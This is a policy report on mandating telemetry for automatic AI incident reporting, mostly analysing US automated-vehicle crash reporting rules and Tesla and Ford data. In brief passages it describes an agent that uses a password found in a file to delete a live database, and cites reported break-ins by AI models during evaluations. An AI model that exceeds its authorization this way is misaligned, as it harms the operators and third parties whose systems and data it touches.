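# Mandatory built-in telemetry for automatic reporting of AI incidents

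## What would it mean for an AI system to report its own incidents?

In automatic incident reporting, a deployed AI system detects signs that something has gone wrong and sends a record of the event to its developer or a public authority, without a person having to file anything. Telemetry is data that a system records about itself and sends elsewhere, as many cars already do to their makers. A mandate would legally require developers of certain AI systems to build in both the detection and the sending. This goes further than an ordinary reporting duty, which covers only the incidents a company knows about, and those may be very few.

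The idea applies mainly to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment service. An agent can delete files, spend money or log in to other people's computers while nobody is watching, and the first person to notice the damage may have no connection to the company that built the agent.

### Incidents, traces and harnesses

"Incident" has no settled meaning in this field. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. That definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim,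 2025) also includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

Harm alone is an awkward test of whether an agent's action counts as an incident. An agent that gets into another firm's server and changes nothing has arguably hurt nobody, but the firm would still want to know. More than 120 organizations, including Nvidia, are drafting a voluntary reporting scheme for such cases. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), its members would report unauthorized access to a third party's system regardless of intent. It therefore makes sense to define an incident as any event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorization, though each law defines the term differently.

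A chatbot's mistake usually fits inside one question and one answer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's incident unfolds across a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. The evidence is therefore the trace, the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and approvals during a task. The part best placed to write the trace is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, carries out its actions and can log them. An Nvidia executive told Axios that he thinks of the harness as "the flight recorder". The comparison is fair as far as visibility goes, but an agent's incident, unlike an airliner's crash, can look exactly like a finished task.

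### From event to action

Suppose a chain of dental clinics asks an AI agent to clear out old test data. One company built the model and another sells the harness. The agent finds a password in a configuration file, uses it to connect to what appears to be a test database, and deletes the database. It held two years of real invoices, which nobody looks for until the accountant needs them seven weeks later. This case is invented, but Wei and Heim's examples of real harms include an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

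People outside the clinics can learn from this event only if something detects it, the system saves a record, someone judges the event against a legal threshold, someone sends a report, and the recipient acts on it.

Detection is the hardest part here. The system needs a trigger, a rule that decides when to save or send telemetry as a possible incident. The database returned "success" for the delete command, and the harness handled thousands of successful commands that day, so a trigger based on error messages would miss the incident, while one based on every deletion would fire all day. A trigger based on deletions of live data would be about right, but it would have to distinguish live data from test data, which the agent itself failed to do.

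Even with a good trigger, the record may be useless or already deleted. The harness might have kept the agent's closing message ("cleanup complete") but not the commands it ran, or the retention period might have ended. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. At seven weeks, the accountant would be too late under either arrangement unless something had flagged the session earlier.

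Someone must then judge whether the event crosses the reporting threshold, the legal line, such as an injury or a sum of damage, above which a company must report. Suppose a backup restores all but nine days of invoices. Reasonable people could disagree about how much damage that is, and about whether the agent exceeded its authorization, given that the password worked and nobody had told it not to use it. The person who decides usually works for the company that would have to report.

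Sending can fail simply because three companies are involved. The clinics complain to the harness vendor, the vendor suspects the model, and the model's developer never hears about it. Wei and Heim note that knowledge of AI incidents may be scattered along the supply chain, so they suggest collecting reports from several kinds of party. Even if a report reaches an authority, it may contain only a date, a product name and the words "data loss", which isn't enough to tell whether the fault lay in the model, the harness or the clinics' habit of leaving passwords in files. If forty similar reports arrive that month, someone also has to notice the resemblance.

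Built-in telemetry can fix problems with detecting incidents, recording them and sending reports. It helps much less with deciding whether an incident meets the reporting threshold. A programmer can write that decision into the trigger, but it is still a judgment. Telemetry does nothing for an authority that lacks the staff to read the reports.

### Four designs that go by the same name

People who want a "black box" for AI may have any of four quite different things in mind.

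One is a recorder that investigators read only after an accident. Cars have event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data around a crash. In February 2024, a Ford running in hands-free mode struck a stationary car in San Antonio and killed the other driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them. It reported that police removed the Ford's airbag module and recovered five seconds of data from before the impact. Federal rules regulate these recordings. This works well once everyone knows there has been a crash, but the clinics' recorder would have gone unread for seven weeks.

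Another design sends telemetry to the developer, who must then report. In April the NTSB (2026) recommended this for new cars capable of Level 2 driving, in which the vehicle steers and controls its speed while the human must keep watching the road. A system in the car would notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes, and the manufacturer would prepare the report. Not all telemetry can support this, as the San Antonio crash also showed. The Ford was enrolled in two of the company's data programs, but one recording ended about five and a half minutes before the impact and the other six seconds before it. Ford had designed the programs to study how its driver-assistance system performed, and the NTSB noted that they did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment.

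Telemetry can also go straight to an authority without passing through anyone at the company. This is attractive if one distrusts the company, but the authority then has to receive and sort the raw alarms. It would have received the alarm for the clinics' deletion within a minute, along with alarms for every routine cleanup that tripped the same trigger, and it would hold data about a great many users who had done nothing wrong. The NTSB's recommendation does not call for sending telemetry directly to an authority.

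Finally, the company can keep the records itself and open them on demand. Ezell and colleagues favor a version of this, in which developers and deployers store complete logs for a set period and share them with investigators on request. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk systems, with logging rules that do not yet apply but set a minimum retention of six months. Pustozerova and colleagues object that an attack planted gradually may be discovered only after that period. This design exposes users the least because nothing leaves the company until an investigator asks, but the investigator has to know about a possible incident before asking.

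The nearest working model for AI incident reporting is the US order on crashes of automated vehicles, which relies on people to file the reports. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes once they have "notice", meaning information from any source that a crash happened or allegedly happened. An employee then logs in to a portal and fills in a web form. The Order doesn't require telemetry, though some manufacturers have plenty of it and others have little. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a manufacturer of driver-assistance systems may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

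### The dispute

The case for a mandate is that companies often do not see the incidents their systems cause, and do not always report the ones they do see. The NTSB (2026) concluded in March that manufacturers often lack the information they need to comply with the crash order, because no federal rule requires Level 2 driver-assistance systems to record crash data. AI developers have missed incidents at first even when they had the records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by its models that the company found by going back through stored transcripts. SecurityWeek reported that a fourth break-in, from January 2026, surfaced only in August. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers also have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

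Companies may fail to report AI incidents because they don't detect them or because they choose to withhold them, and the remedies differ. Telemetry sent to the developer would fix most of the detection problem. It would not stop a company from withholding what it finds, which requires telemetry sent to an authority or records that an authority can open. Advocates of a mandate make a better case when they specify which problem they mean.

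Surveillance is the objection to a mandate that will matter most to ordinary users. A full trace of the clinics' job could contain patients' names and what they paid for. Agents' traces in general contain whatever people typed and whatever the agent read on their behalf. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried about leaks from incident reports and about attacks on the reporting infrastructure itself. These worries are reasonable, because a central store of failures and the inputs that caused them would be valuable to attackers.

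Another worry is false alarms, on which there is at least some data. After its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent. Claude then read the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. This can be read as a warning about how many false alarms simple triggers produce at scale, or as good news, because a model did a second reading that no human team could have done. But the search was deliberately broad and covered the company's own records, so it is weak evidence of how often a trigger designed for customers' work would raise false alarms.

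Nobody has a good estimate of what a telemetry mandate would cost. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) puts the labor of complying with the crash order at about $2.4 million a year across all companies, based on an estimated 9,574 reports at two hours each. This small sum covers filling in forms but excludes sensors, transmission and storage, which would make up most of the cost a mandate would add. Some manufacturers have already paid for these and others have not.

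The last objection is that developers can game the system. Whoever writes the trigger decides what the system detects, and a developer facing penalties has an incentive to write it narrowly, estimate damage just under the threshold, or sell a harness that logs less. Wei and Heim found across nine safety-critical industries that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, because the prospect of fines deters people who would otherwise come forward. Automatic reporting removes the choice of whether to report a detected incident, but not the choice of what to detect. A reporting duty without telemetry has a similar problem, since a company that must report only the incidents it knows about has an incentive not to find out about them.

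Better data could settle much of this. The most useful figure would be the share of incidents that go unreported without telemetry, but estimating it requires a second source to check the reports against. A study that Wei and Heim cite did this for one narrow type of aviation event, and estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US regulator's reporting systems. The case for a mandate would be weak if AI incidents were reported at close to that rate without any telemetry. It would be strong if comparable products had large reporting gaps, and the gaps were larger for products that sent less data back to their developers.

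However, a high count of new reports would be enough only if the reports led to recalls, fixes or warnings that press coverage and complaints would not have produced anyway. The objections can be tested in a similar way, by measuring how many alarms are false, whether investigators can still use a trace after the personal data is removed, and whether reported damage clusters suspiciously just below the threshold. Almost none of these figures exist for AI agents, but some exist for cars because 106 companies with very unequal telemetry now report under the same order.

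## How does crash reporting for automated vehicles work?

NHTSA already had a crash reporting rule when it issued the Order in 2021, but that rule was of little use for automated vehicles. Under it, some manufacturers submit data on deaths and injuries every quarter. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 filing, lists the gaps. A manufacturer could leave out a death unless somebody had alleged a defect, its reports didn't show whether the vehicle had automation, and a company that only operated robotaxis didn't have to report.

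The Order fills these gaps using 49 U.S.C. 30166(g), a clause in the vehicle safety statute that allows NHTSA to "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". The clause lets NHTSA demand information from particular companies, so the Order binds only those that NHTSA names in an attached list and serves with a copy. A start-up that puts a self-driving van on the road has no duty under the Order until NHTSA adds it to the list.

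The statute counts driving automation as "motor vehicle equipment", so NHTSA could name the chipmakers Nvidia and Qualcomm in its Standing General Order alongside Ford, Ferrari and a bus operator. The original Order went to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The 2023 version named about 114, and the current one names 106. Individual owners and independent dealers have no duties under it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

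### What counts as a reportable crash

The Order defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, so a near miss doesn't count. The automated vehicle itself doesn't have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag and the two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi is part of the crash as long as its braking contributed or someone alleges that it did.

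The automation must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds, so a crash may count even if the driver took back control well before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) defends the 30-second window by arguing that handing over control takes time and that drivers can be confused about whether they or the system are driving. The agency adds that changing the window would make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

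International rules for driver assistance draw this line differently. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. In its original version, a "safety-critical occurrence" is a collision that happens while the system is in "On" mode and either leaves someone needing medical assistance or sets off an airbag or similar protection. "On" includes standby, but the definition has no look-back period. Read alone, it would exclude a crash in which the driver switched the system off two seconds before impact, although the Order would cover it.

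According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, proposed text for the regulation would require manufacturers to report these occurrences to approval authorities and file periodic reports. The site also records that the countries that apply the regulation later voted 41 to 0 for an annex on how authorities should share incident information with each other.

### Notice and the form

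A company has to report a crash that meets the definition only once it has notice of the crash. Notice can come from almost any source, including signals from the vehicle, test reports, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. Information counts as notice even if the company hasn't verified it or doesn't believe it. The same standard applies to each fact that makes a crash reportable. For example, a manufacturer might hear in March that one of its cars bumped another, and then receive a letter in May in which a lawyer alleges that a passenger went to the hospital. Under the Order's wording, the company has notice of the hospital visit when the letter arrives.

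Under the Order, a company must report the crashes it learns about and update its reports when it receives new information. But according to NHTSA's data page, the company is "not required to take additional affirmative actions to gather further details". A manufacturer whose cars transmit no data can therefore miss a crash and still comply.

The web form offers two report types, "5-Day" and "Monthly", which ask for the same information. The fields cover the vehicle, the road, the damage, the airbags, whether the automation was engaged, how the company learned of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its automation was designed for. The form also includes a free-text narrative. If the company lacks an answer when the report is due, it files what it has and explains the gap. It can't edit a report after submitting it, so it must submit a complete new version to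 correct anything.

The form gives NHTSA enough information to decide whether to ask for more, which is the form's purpose. One field covers data availability, and investigators can request further information in a follow-up.

### The rules since June 2025

The current version of the Order took effect on June 16, 2025. It has two reporting tracks, and both have stricter rules for fully automated vehicles than for Level 2 vehicles.

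| Report | Applies to | What makes the crash reportable | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day | ADS and Level 2 | A death, a person taken to the hospital for treatment, a struck vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployment | Five calendar days after notice |
| Five-day | ADS only | A vehicle towed away | Five calendar days after notice |
| Monthly | ADS only | A lesser crash with damage expected to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | 15th of the month after notice |
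| Update | Crashes already in a five-day report | Materially new information in any of nine fields | 15th of the month after the new information arrives |

A vulnerable road user is anyone who isn't inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so the term covers motorcyclists as well as pedestrians and people in wheelchairs. The injury or airbag deployment can occur in any vehicle involved in the crash. If a robotaxi hits a pickup truck and only the pickup's airbag deploys, the robotaxi's operator must still file a report within five days.

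Suppose a robotaxi pulls away from the curb and scrapes a parked van. Nobody is hurt, neither vehicle needs a tow, and the repair will cost about $600. The crash meets none of the criteria for a five-day report, but the company must still report it by the 15th of the next month because the robotaxi struck the van. If the van had instead backed into the stationary robotaxi and caused the same damage, nobody would have to report it, because the damage is under $1,000. If the damage had been $1,400, the company would have to report the crash. If an ambulance had taken the robotaxi's passenger to the hospital with a sore neck, the company would have to report within five days, regardless of which vehicle hit the other.

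Suppose a driver is using Level 2 assistance on a highway when the car drifts into a guardrail. The airbags don't deploy and the driver is unhurt, but the car has $9,000 of damage and has to be towed. The manufacturer doesn't have to report the crash, because towing and property damage trigger a report only in ADS crashes. This is true even if the car sent the manufacturer a full recording within seconds.

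So the $600 scrape is reported to NHTSA and the $9,000 crash is not. NHTSA says an ADS warrants closer oversight because it does all the driving without a driver's involvement. That is a fair reason to want more reports about robotaxis, but a weaker reason to ignore the guardrail crash, because a drift out of the lane while the assistance is running might reveal a defect in it.

### How the rules loosened

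The company would once have had to report the guardrail crash quickly. According to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), the 2021 rules gave companies one calendar day after notice to report a serious crash and required an update at ten days. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) followed within weeks, but it only replaced a PDF form with the web form and did not change the reporting criteria.

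NHTSA first significantly loosened the reporting rules in May 2023. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, describe a new five-day deadline for crashes with a tow-away or an airbag deployment but no death, hospital trip or vulnerable road user. The one-day deadline stayed for more serious crashes. A report on the guardrail crash would have been due within one day under the 2021 rules and within five under the 2023 rules. They also describe a revised definition of "engaged" and a clarification of "notice".

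The 2025 version replaced the one-day deadline with a five-day one. Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, and that haste made the reports less accurate. NHTSA conceded that its own follow-up often didn't happen for several days anyway. It also found that most companies contacted it directly as soon as they learned of a noteworthy crash. This is a reasonable case for five days, though part of it depends on direct contact that the Order doesn't require. NHTSA didn't allow more than five days because evidence might disappear, and it later refused an industry request to count business days instead of calendar days.

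The same revision ended the mandatory ten-day update. A company now updates a report only when it learns something materially new. NHTSA expects this to happen for 9 percent of Level 2 crashes and 4 percent of ADS crashes on the five-day track. If those estimates are about right, most of the ten-day updates would have contained nothing materially new.

NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Under the old rules, an ADS developer, a vehicle manufacturer and a fleet operator might all have had to file, and the agency found that the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. Each company must now report the crash or make sure that another has, and must still file if it has materially different information. This is a sensible rule for a supply chain. If a similar rule had applied to the dental clinics' deleted invoices, the harness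 vendor and the model's developer would both have been responsible, once they had notice, until one of them filed.

The end of empty monthly reports seems to me the most underrated loss,

 though it looks like mere tidying. A company with no crashes to declare used to have to file a report confirming that. NHTSA now wants reports only when there is something to report, which spares everyone some paperwork. But an empty month can now mean that there were no crashes, that the company heard of none, or that it failed to file. The old confirmation covered only what the company knew, so it was weak evidence of safety. It did at least oblige someone to put the claim in writing, with penalties for an untruthful answer.

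Finally, NHTSA narrowed which crashes must be reported. Before 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash, however slight. The $1,000 threshold and its attached conditions exclude many cases in which another driver bumped a stationary vehicle. After thousands of reports, NHTSA considers such "fender bender" incidents less likely to yield anything it can act on, and it prefers to focus on severe crashes. It accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while standing still, but points out that it still receives reports of the serious ones. It may, however, miss patterns of minor crashes. A robotaxi that keeps stopping in awkward places might be hit lightly from behind a dozen times before anyone gets hurt, and none of those crashes would have to be reported.

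NHTSA gives only a general reason for dropping Level 2 tow-aways, which is that it wants to focus on the reports that had most informed its safety reviews. None of these changes is retroactive, and NHTSA can still penalize a company for failing to report under an older version of the order.

### The 2026 request to continue

Besides the vehicle safety statute, the Order must satisfy the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before it collects information from the public. Nobody has to respond to a request for information that lacks a valid OMB number. OMB approved the crash reports for three years in March 2023, so in March 2026 NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) proposed three more years.

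NHTSA received fourteen comments, four of them from the same person. Most supported the extension but asked for changes, all of which NHTSA declined. In late May it announced that it would keep the Order unchanged and submit the request to OMB, with another 30 days for comment. In its March notice, NHTSA had described the collection as "currently approved", but in the May notice it asked OMB to reinstate a "previously approved" one. This suggests that the approval expired between the two notices, which a company facing a penalty for that period might try to use in its defense. Reports kept arriving regardless, and NHTSA's published data run to mid-May.

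The three-year period in the request applies to OMB's approval. The Order has a separate three-year term, which began when NHTSA issued the current version in April 2025 and ends in April 2028.

Some of the rejected comments came close to asking for a telemetry mandate. They proposed independent verification of reports, with measures such as real-time checks by third parties and cryptographic audit ledgers, which are logs that can't be altered undetected. NHTSA answered that new hardware or software design standards fall outside an incident reporting framework. It also argued that verification would delay reports, which it accepts on the basis of mere allegations so that it can learn of crashes while the evidence is fresh. The delay argument applies to checking each report before submission, but not to a recorder that fills in the facts automatically, which could make reports faster. The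 scope argument is harder to answer, and it implies that anyone who wants built-in telemetry in cars should seek a safety standard or a new law instead of another amendment to the Order.

NHTSA also refused to add near misses to the Order because of the extra burden on industry. It refused to add total mileage because it uses the Order to detect defects early, not to compare companies. One commenter wanted to drop Level 2 systems from the Order, but NHTSA replied that the Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

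The agency plans to turn the Order into a permanent regulation. The law firm Sidley notes that the proposed rule would largely codify the existing requirements but may also expand them, so it could include some of the rejected ideas.

### The repository that would replace the Order

Congress may act first. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would create a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository. It would also end the Order for ADS vehicles once companies had to comply with the new rules. Level 2 vehicles would stay under the Order.

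The repository would collect reports of the same serious ADS crashes that companies must now report within five days, including tow-aways, with the same 30-second window. A manufacturer would have until 30 days after the crash or 10 days after notice, whichever came later. A robotaxi company that learns of a crash within a minute would therefore have 30 days to report it instead of five. The report would cover the time and place, the vehicles, any injuries, whether a vulnerable road user was involved, whether a local authority investigated, and a summary of the circumstances. As under the Order, the manufacturer would have to supply only what it knew. The bill's repository provisions don't require telemetry.

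Companies would no longer file monthly reports of lesser crashes, such as the robotaxi's $600 scrape. Only manufacturers would have to report, whereas the Order also covers companies that operate the vehicles without making them.

In exchange, manufacturers would have to report every quarter how many miles their vehicles had driven with the ADS engaged, including miles in paid service. The Order has never given the public this mileage data, which would let anyone calculate a crash rate instead of just a crash count. The mileage requirement would expire five years after the final rule. State agencies would gain access to the crash reports, but states could no longer demand their own unless their requirements were identical to the federal ones.

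It is doubtful that any of this will become law. Representative Bob Latta introduced the bill on February 5, 2026, and it advanced five days later by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the draft, though she predicted that the two parties would eventually agree on a framework. The outlet attributed the vote to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, but the bill tracker Congress Docket shows that a subcommittee voted to send the bill to the full committee.

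On May 21, the full committee then approved a broader motor vehicle bill, but not the SELF DRIVE Act (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), written in mid-June, reports that the broader bill has no major provisions on automated vehicles. It also reports that the committee had still not reached a bipartisan consensus on the SELF DRIVE Act, though its leaders hoped to include the act in a larger transportation package.

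Another House committee, Transportation and Infrastructure, took the opposite approach on May 22, voting 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, which covers self-driving trucks and buses. Peters and colleagues report that the bill would direct the Department of Transportation to formalize the Order's reporting requirements for those vehicles, and would commission a study of whether NHTSA's current ADS reporting is adequate for public safety.

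The SELF DRIVE Act set September 30, 2026 as the deadline for the final rule creating the repository, and that date has passed. If the bill hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

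## Does built-in telemetry reduce underreporting?

Built-in telemetry probably reduces underreporting a great deal for crashes that set off an airbag, and by an unknown amount for other crashes. The evidence comes mainly from the crash reports that car makers filed under the Order between July 2021 and December 2025. Tesla's cars automatically alert the company to many of their crashes, while most of its competitors wait for a customer to contact them. Tesla filed far more reports than all its competitors combined, but it also differs from them in other ways, some of which could cause more crashes.

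NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the best account of what happens without a crash signal. It covers the San Antonio crash of February 2024 and another in Philadelphia eight days later. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 miles an hour.

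### How Ford found out

The San Antonio crash happened on February 24. Ford learned of it 13 days later, on March 8, because the driver had posted about it on an owners' forum that Ford's staff monitor. The next day Ford got the police report and filed its own report with NHTSA.

The Philadelphia crash happened on March 3 and killed two men whose cars had stopped in the left lane. On April 2, a state police officer asked an NTSB investigator whether the board had any experience with BlueCruise. That question led the NTSB to contact Ford on April 4, and Ford first learned of the crash then, 32 days after it happened. Ford had no duty to report either crash before learning of it, because the Order's deadlines run from notice.

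Yet both cars were enrolled in two Ford telematics programs (telematics is the car industry's word for telemetry), and in San Antonio both programs' recordings ended before the crash. One program records speed, acceleration and BlueCruise status once a second on approved highways, then uploads the data periodically when the signal allows. In Philadelphia, it captured none of the trip, and its last data came from the previous evening.

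The other program covers a random sample of cars and sends a few values when the system that monitors the driver's gaze changes state, such as when it issues an alert. In Philadelphia, it last sent data 23 seconds before the crash. Without an airbag signal from either program, the data on Ford's servers from a fatal crash would have looked much like a trip record with the end missing.

A third Ford system, 911 Assist, did react to the Philadelphia crash. About two seconds after impact, it started an emergency call through the driver's phone, but it needed several attempts and about seven minutes to complete the call. The operator would have heard a recorded message that a Mustang Mach-E had been in a frontal crash at 64 miles an hour and that its airbags had deployed. The NTSB couldn't confirm that Philadelphia's emergency services received the call, and Ford suggested the call may have gone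 to a center across the river in New Jersey.

Ford also collects data on these calls, including the state of the airbags but not whether BlueCruise was on. So one Ford program recorded that the car was in hands-free mode 23 seconds before the crash, and another recorded that the airbags deployed. The Order covers any crash within 30 seconds of Level 2 use, so the two records together describe a reportable crash. But Ford hadn't designed either program to find reportable crashes. Ford also removes identifying information from its driving data for routine analysis, which would make the records harder to match.

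This is more encouraging than a missing sensor, since the car had already measured what mattered. But it wouldn't have helped in San Antonio. 911 Assist is off by default, and the police there received no call from the car.

Investigators had trouble getting data even once they had the cars. The module that should have stored BlueCruise data and camera images recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power as the cause, but the hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived, and the NTSB never found out why the data was missing. The police could read the airbag modules themselves, but investigators needed Ford's help to read the modules that store data on BlueCruise and the driver's gaze, and one of those also required a special tool from a supplier. The NTSB said that without that help, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined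 whether BlueCruise was on.

Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16, and the source of 11 is unknown. The database lists telematics as the source of two, but one of those involved Ford's own testing of a developmental system, and the driver reported the other crash, according to its description. Telemetry may have alerted Ford to a customer's crash, but no report clearly shows that it did.

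### A lopsided database

The NTSB then compared Ford with other makers. Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 percent of the total. The next two makers had filed 99 and 60. Eight more had each filed 10 to 31, and nine had each filed fewer than ten.

Telematics was the source for 83 percent of Tesla's reports and about 74 percent of reports from all makers, including Tesla. The NTSB doesn't give a breakdown for the other makers as a group, but its percentages allow a rough estimate. Tesla's 2,439 reports are 85 percent of the total, so the total is about 2,870, and the other makers account for about 430.

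| Maker | Telematics as source | Other sources | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | about 2,024 | about 415 | 2,439 |
| All other makers | about 100 | about 330 | about 430 |
| Total | about 2,120 | about 750 | about 2,870 |

When telematics reports are excluded for every maker, Tesla has about 415 reports and all other makers combined have 330. Tesla's share falls from 85 percent to about 56 percent. Its lead over the runner-up falls from 25 times as many reports to about four times as many, even with all of the runner-up's reports counted. Telemetry therefore accounts for most of the gap, but Tesla is still an outlier without it.

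Without telematics, Tesla would have reported at least 415 crashes. It would still have learned of some of the other 2,024 later, from a customer or a lawyer, but the database can't show how many.

NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), which covered the first ten months of data, warned that a carmaker with advanced telemetry might report more crashes because it learns of more. It also noted that a carmaker may hear about a crash from the owner and still not report it, because the owner doesn't mention that the automation was on and the car has no record of it.

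Reports that depend on customers can also be erratic. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* gave the early counts as 273 for Tesla and 90 for Honda, out of 392. By the end of 2025, no maker except Tesla had more than 99, so Honda's total grew by at most nine in three and a half years. Crashes among Honda drivers are unlikely to have slowed that much. NHTSA appears to drop reports that turn out not to have been required, which may explain part of the slowdown in reports.

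### Could something else explain the gap?

Tesla might simply have more cars on the road with a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary of an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, counts 2,031,220 Teslas with the system as of December 2023. But the NTSB cites an industry study of nine other makers that together account for 80 percent of the US passenger fleet. Of their 2023 models, 54 percent had lane centering. Cars with lane centering also have adaptive cruise control, and the two together make a Level 2 system.

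If those nine makers sold 10 million vehicles of that model year (a round guess), about 5.4 million of them could run Level 2, more than twice Tesla's whole Autopilot fleet. Fleet size therefore makes Tesla's lead harder to explain. A 2022 Associated Press story in the South China Morning Post, *US likely to single out Tesla for crashes involving Autopilot*, similarly put Tesla's crash rate per 1,000 vehicles substantially above the rates of other makers that supplied figures.

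However, drivers may rarely use a car's Level 2 system, so miles driven with the system on would be a much better measure. Electrek believes Tesla has more of these miles than any other maker (*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026). That is plausible, but the Order doesn't require makers to report mileage. As *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out, researchers have to rely on crash rates that makers choose to publish.

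If every maker's system crashed equally often per mile and every maker learned of the same share of its crashes, Tesla's drivers would have to cover 5.7 times as many assisted miles as all other makers' drivers combined to explain all the reports. To explain only the reports from sources other than telematics, they would need about 1.3 times as many, which is much easier to believe. Telemetry and heavy use together could therefore account for the whole gap, without Tesla's system being any more dangerous than the others.

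NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a longer document from the Autopilot investigation, states that Tesla's telematics "do not fully account for the difference" between its crash reports and those of other makers. After comparing the systems' designs, the agency called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing weak monitoring of drivers' attention with a permissive system. It judged the crashes by their circumstances, such as how long a hazard had been visible, as well as by report counts. This was wise because, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains, such counts can't rank systems by safety. They mix up how a system behaves with how much people use it and where.

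Tesla's higher count probably reflects better detection, more use and some real difference in safety. The data can't separate the effect of use from the effect of safety. This matters less for a telemetry mandate than for Tesla, because the case for a mandate depends on how many crashes the other makers are missing.

### Would the crashes have come to light anyway?

Fatal crashes are the most likely to become known without telemetry, because the police investigate them, newspapers write about them and families hire lawyers. If a manufacturer without crash telemetry misses mostly milder crashes, fatal crashes should make up a larger share of its reports than they do for manufacturers with telemetry.

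Deaths make up a larger share of Ford's reports than of Tesla's. Three of Ford's 35 reports, or 8.6 percent, involved a death. Of 510 Tesla crashes that NHTSA gathered through the Order in 2022 and 2023, 14 were fatal, or 2.7 percent. If Ford's true share were the same as Tesla's, its three fatal crashes would imply about 110 reportable crashes. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only three crashes. Even if Ford had the same true share and reported every crash, there would be about a 7 percent chance of seeing three or more fatal crashes in 35. Ford's hands-free mode also works only on certain highways, where crashes happen at higher speeds, which could make its true share higher than Tesla's.

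Tesla's reports allow another rough estimate of other makers' underreporting. About 415 of Tesla's 2,439 reports came from sources other than telematics. If other makers learned of the same share of their crashes from such sources, their 330 reports from those sources would imply about 1,940 crashes. They filed about 430 reports in total, so about 1,500 crashes would be missing. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the crashes Tesla detected through telematics would have come to light later without it.

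Both methods are weak, but both indicate that makers without crash telemetry probably miss most of their reportable crashes. The NTSB gave no number, concluding only that the Level 2 database likely doesn't reflect the full extent of these crashes.

Telemetry can reveal that driver assistance was engaged in a crash the public already knew about. By October, Electrek had matched nine of Tesla's reports to fatal crashes that the press had covered as ordinary accidents. In one, in Moraine, Ohio, a car killed a motorcyclist, and local outlets described the car only as a sedan. Tesla reported that the car was a Model X and that driver assistance was engaged, the fact that made the crash reportable.

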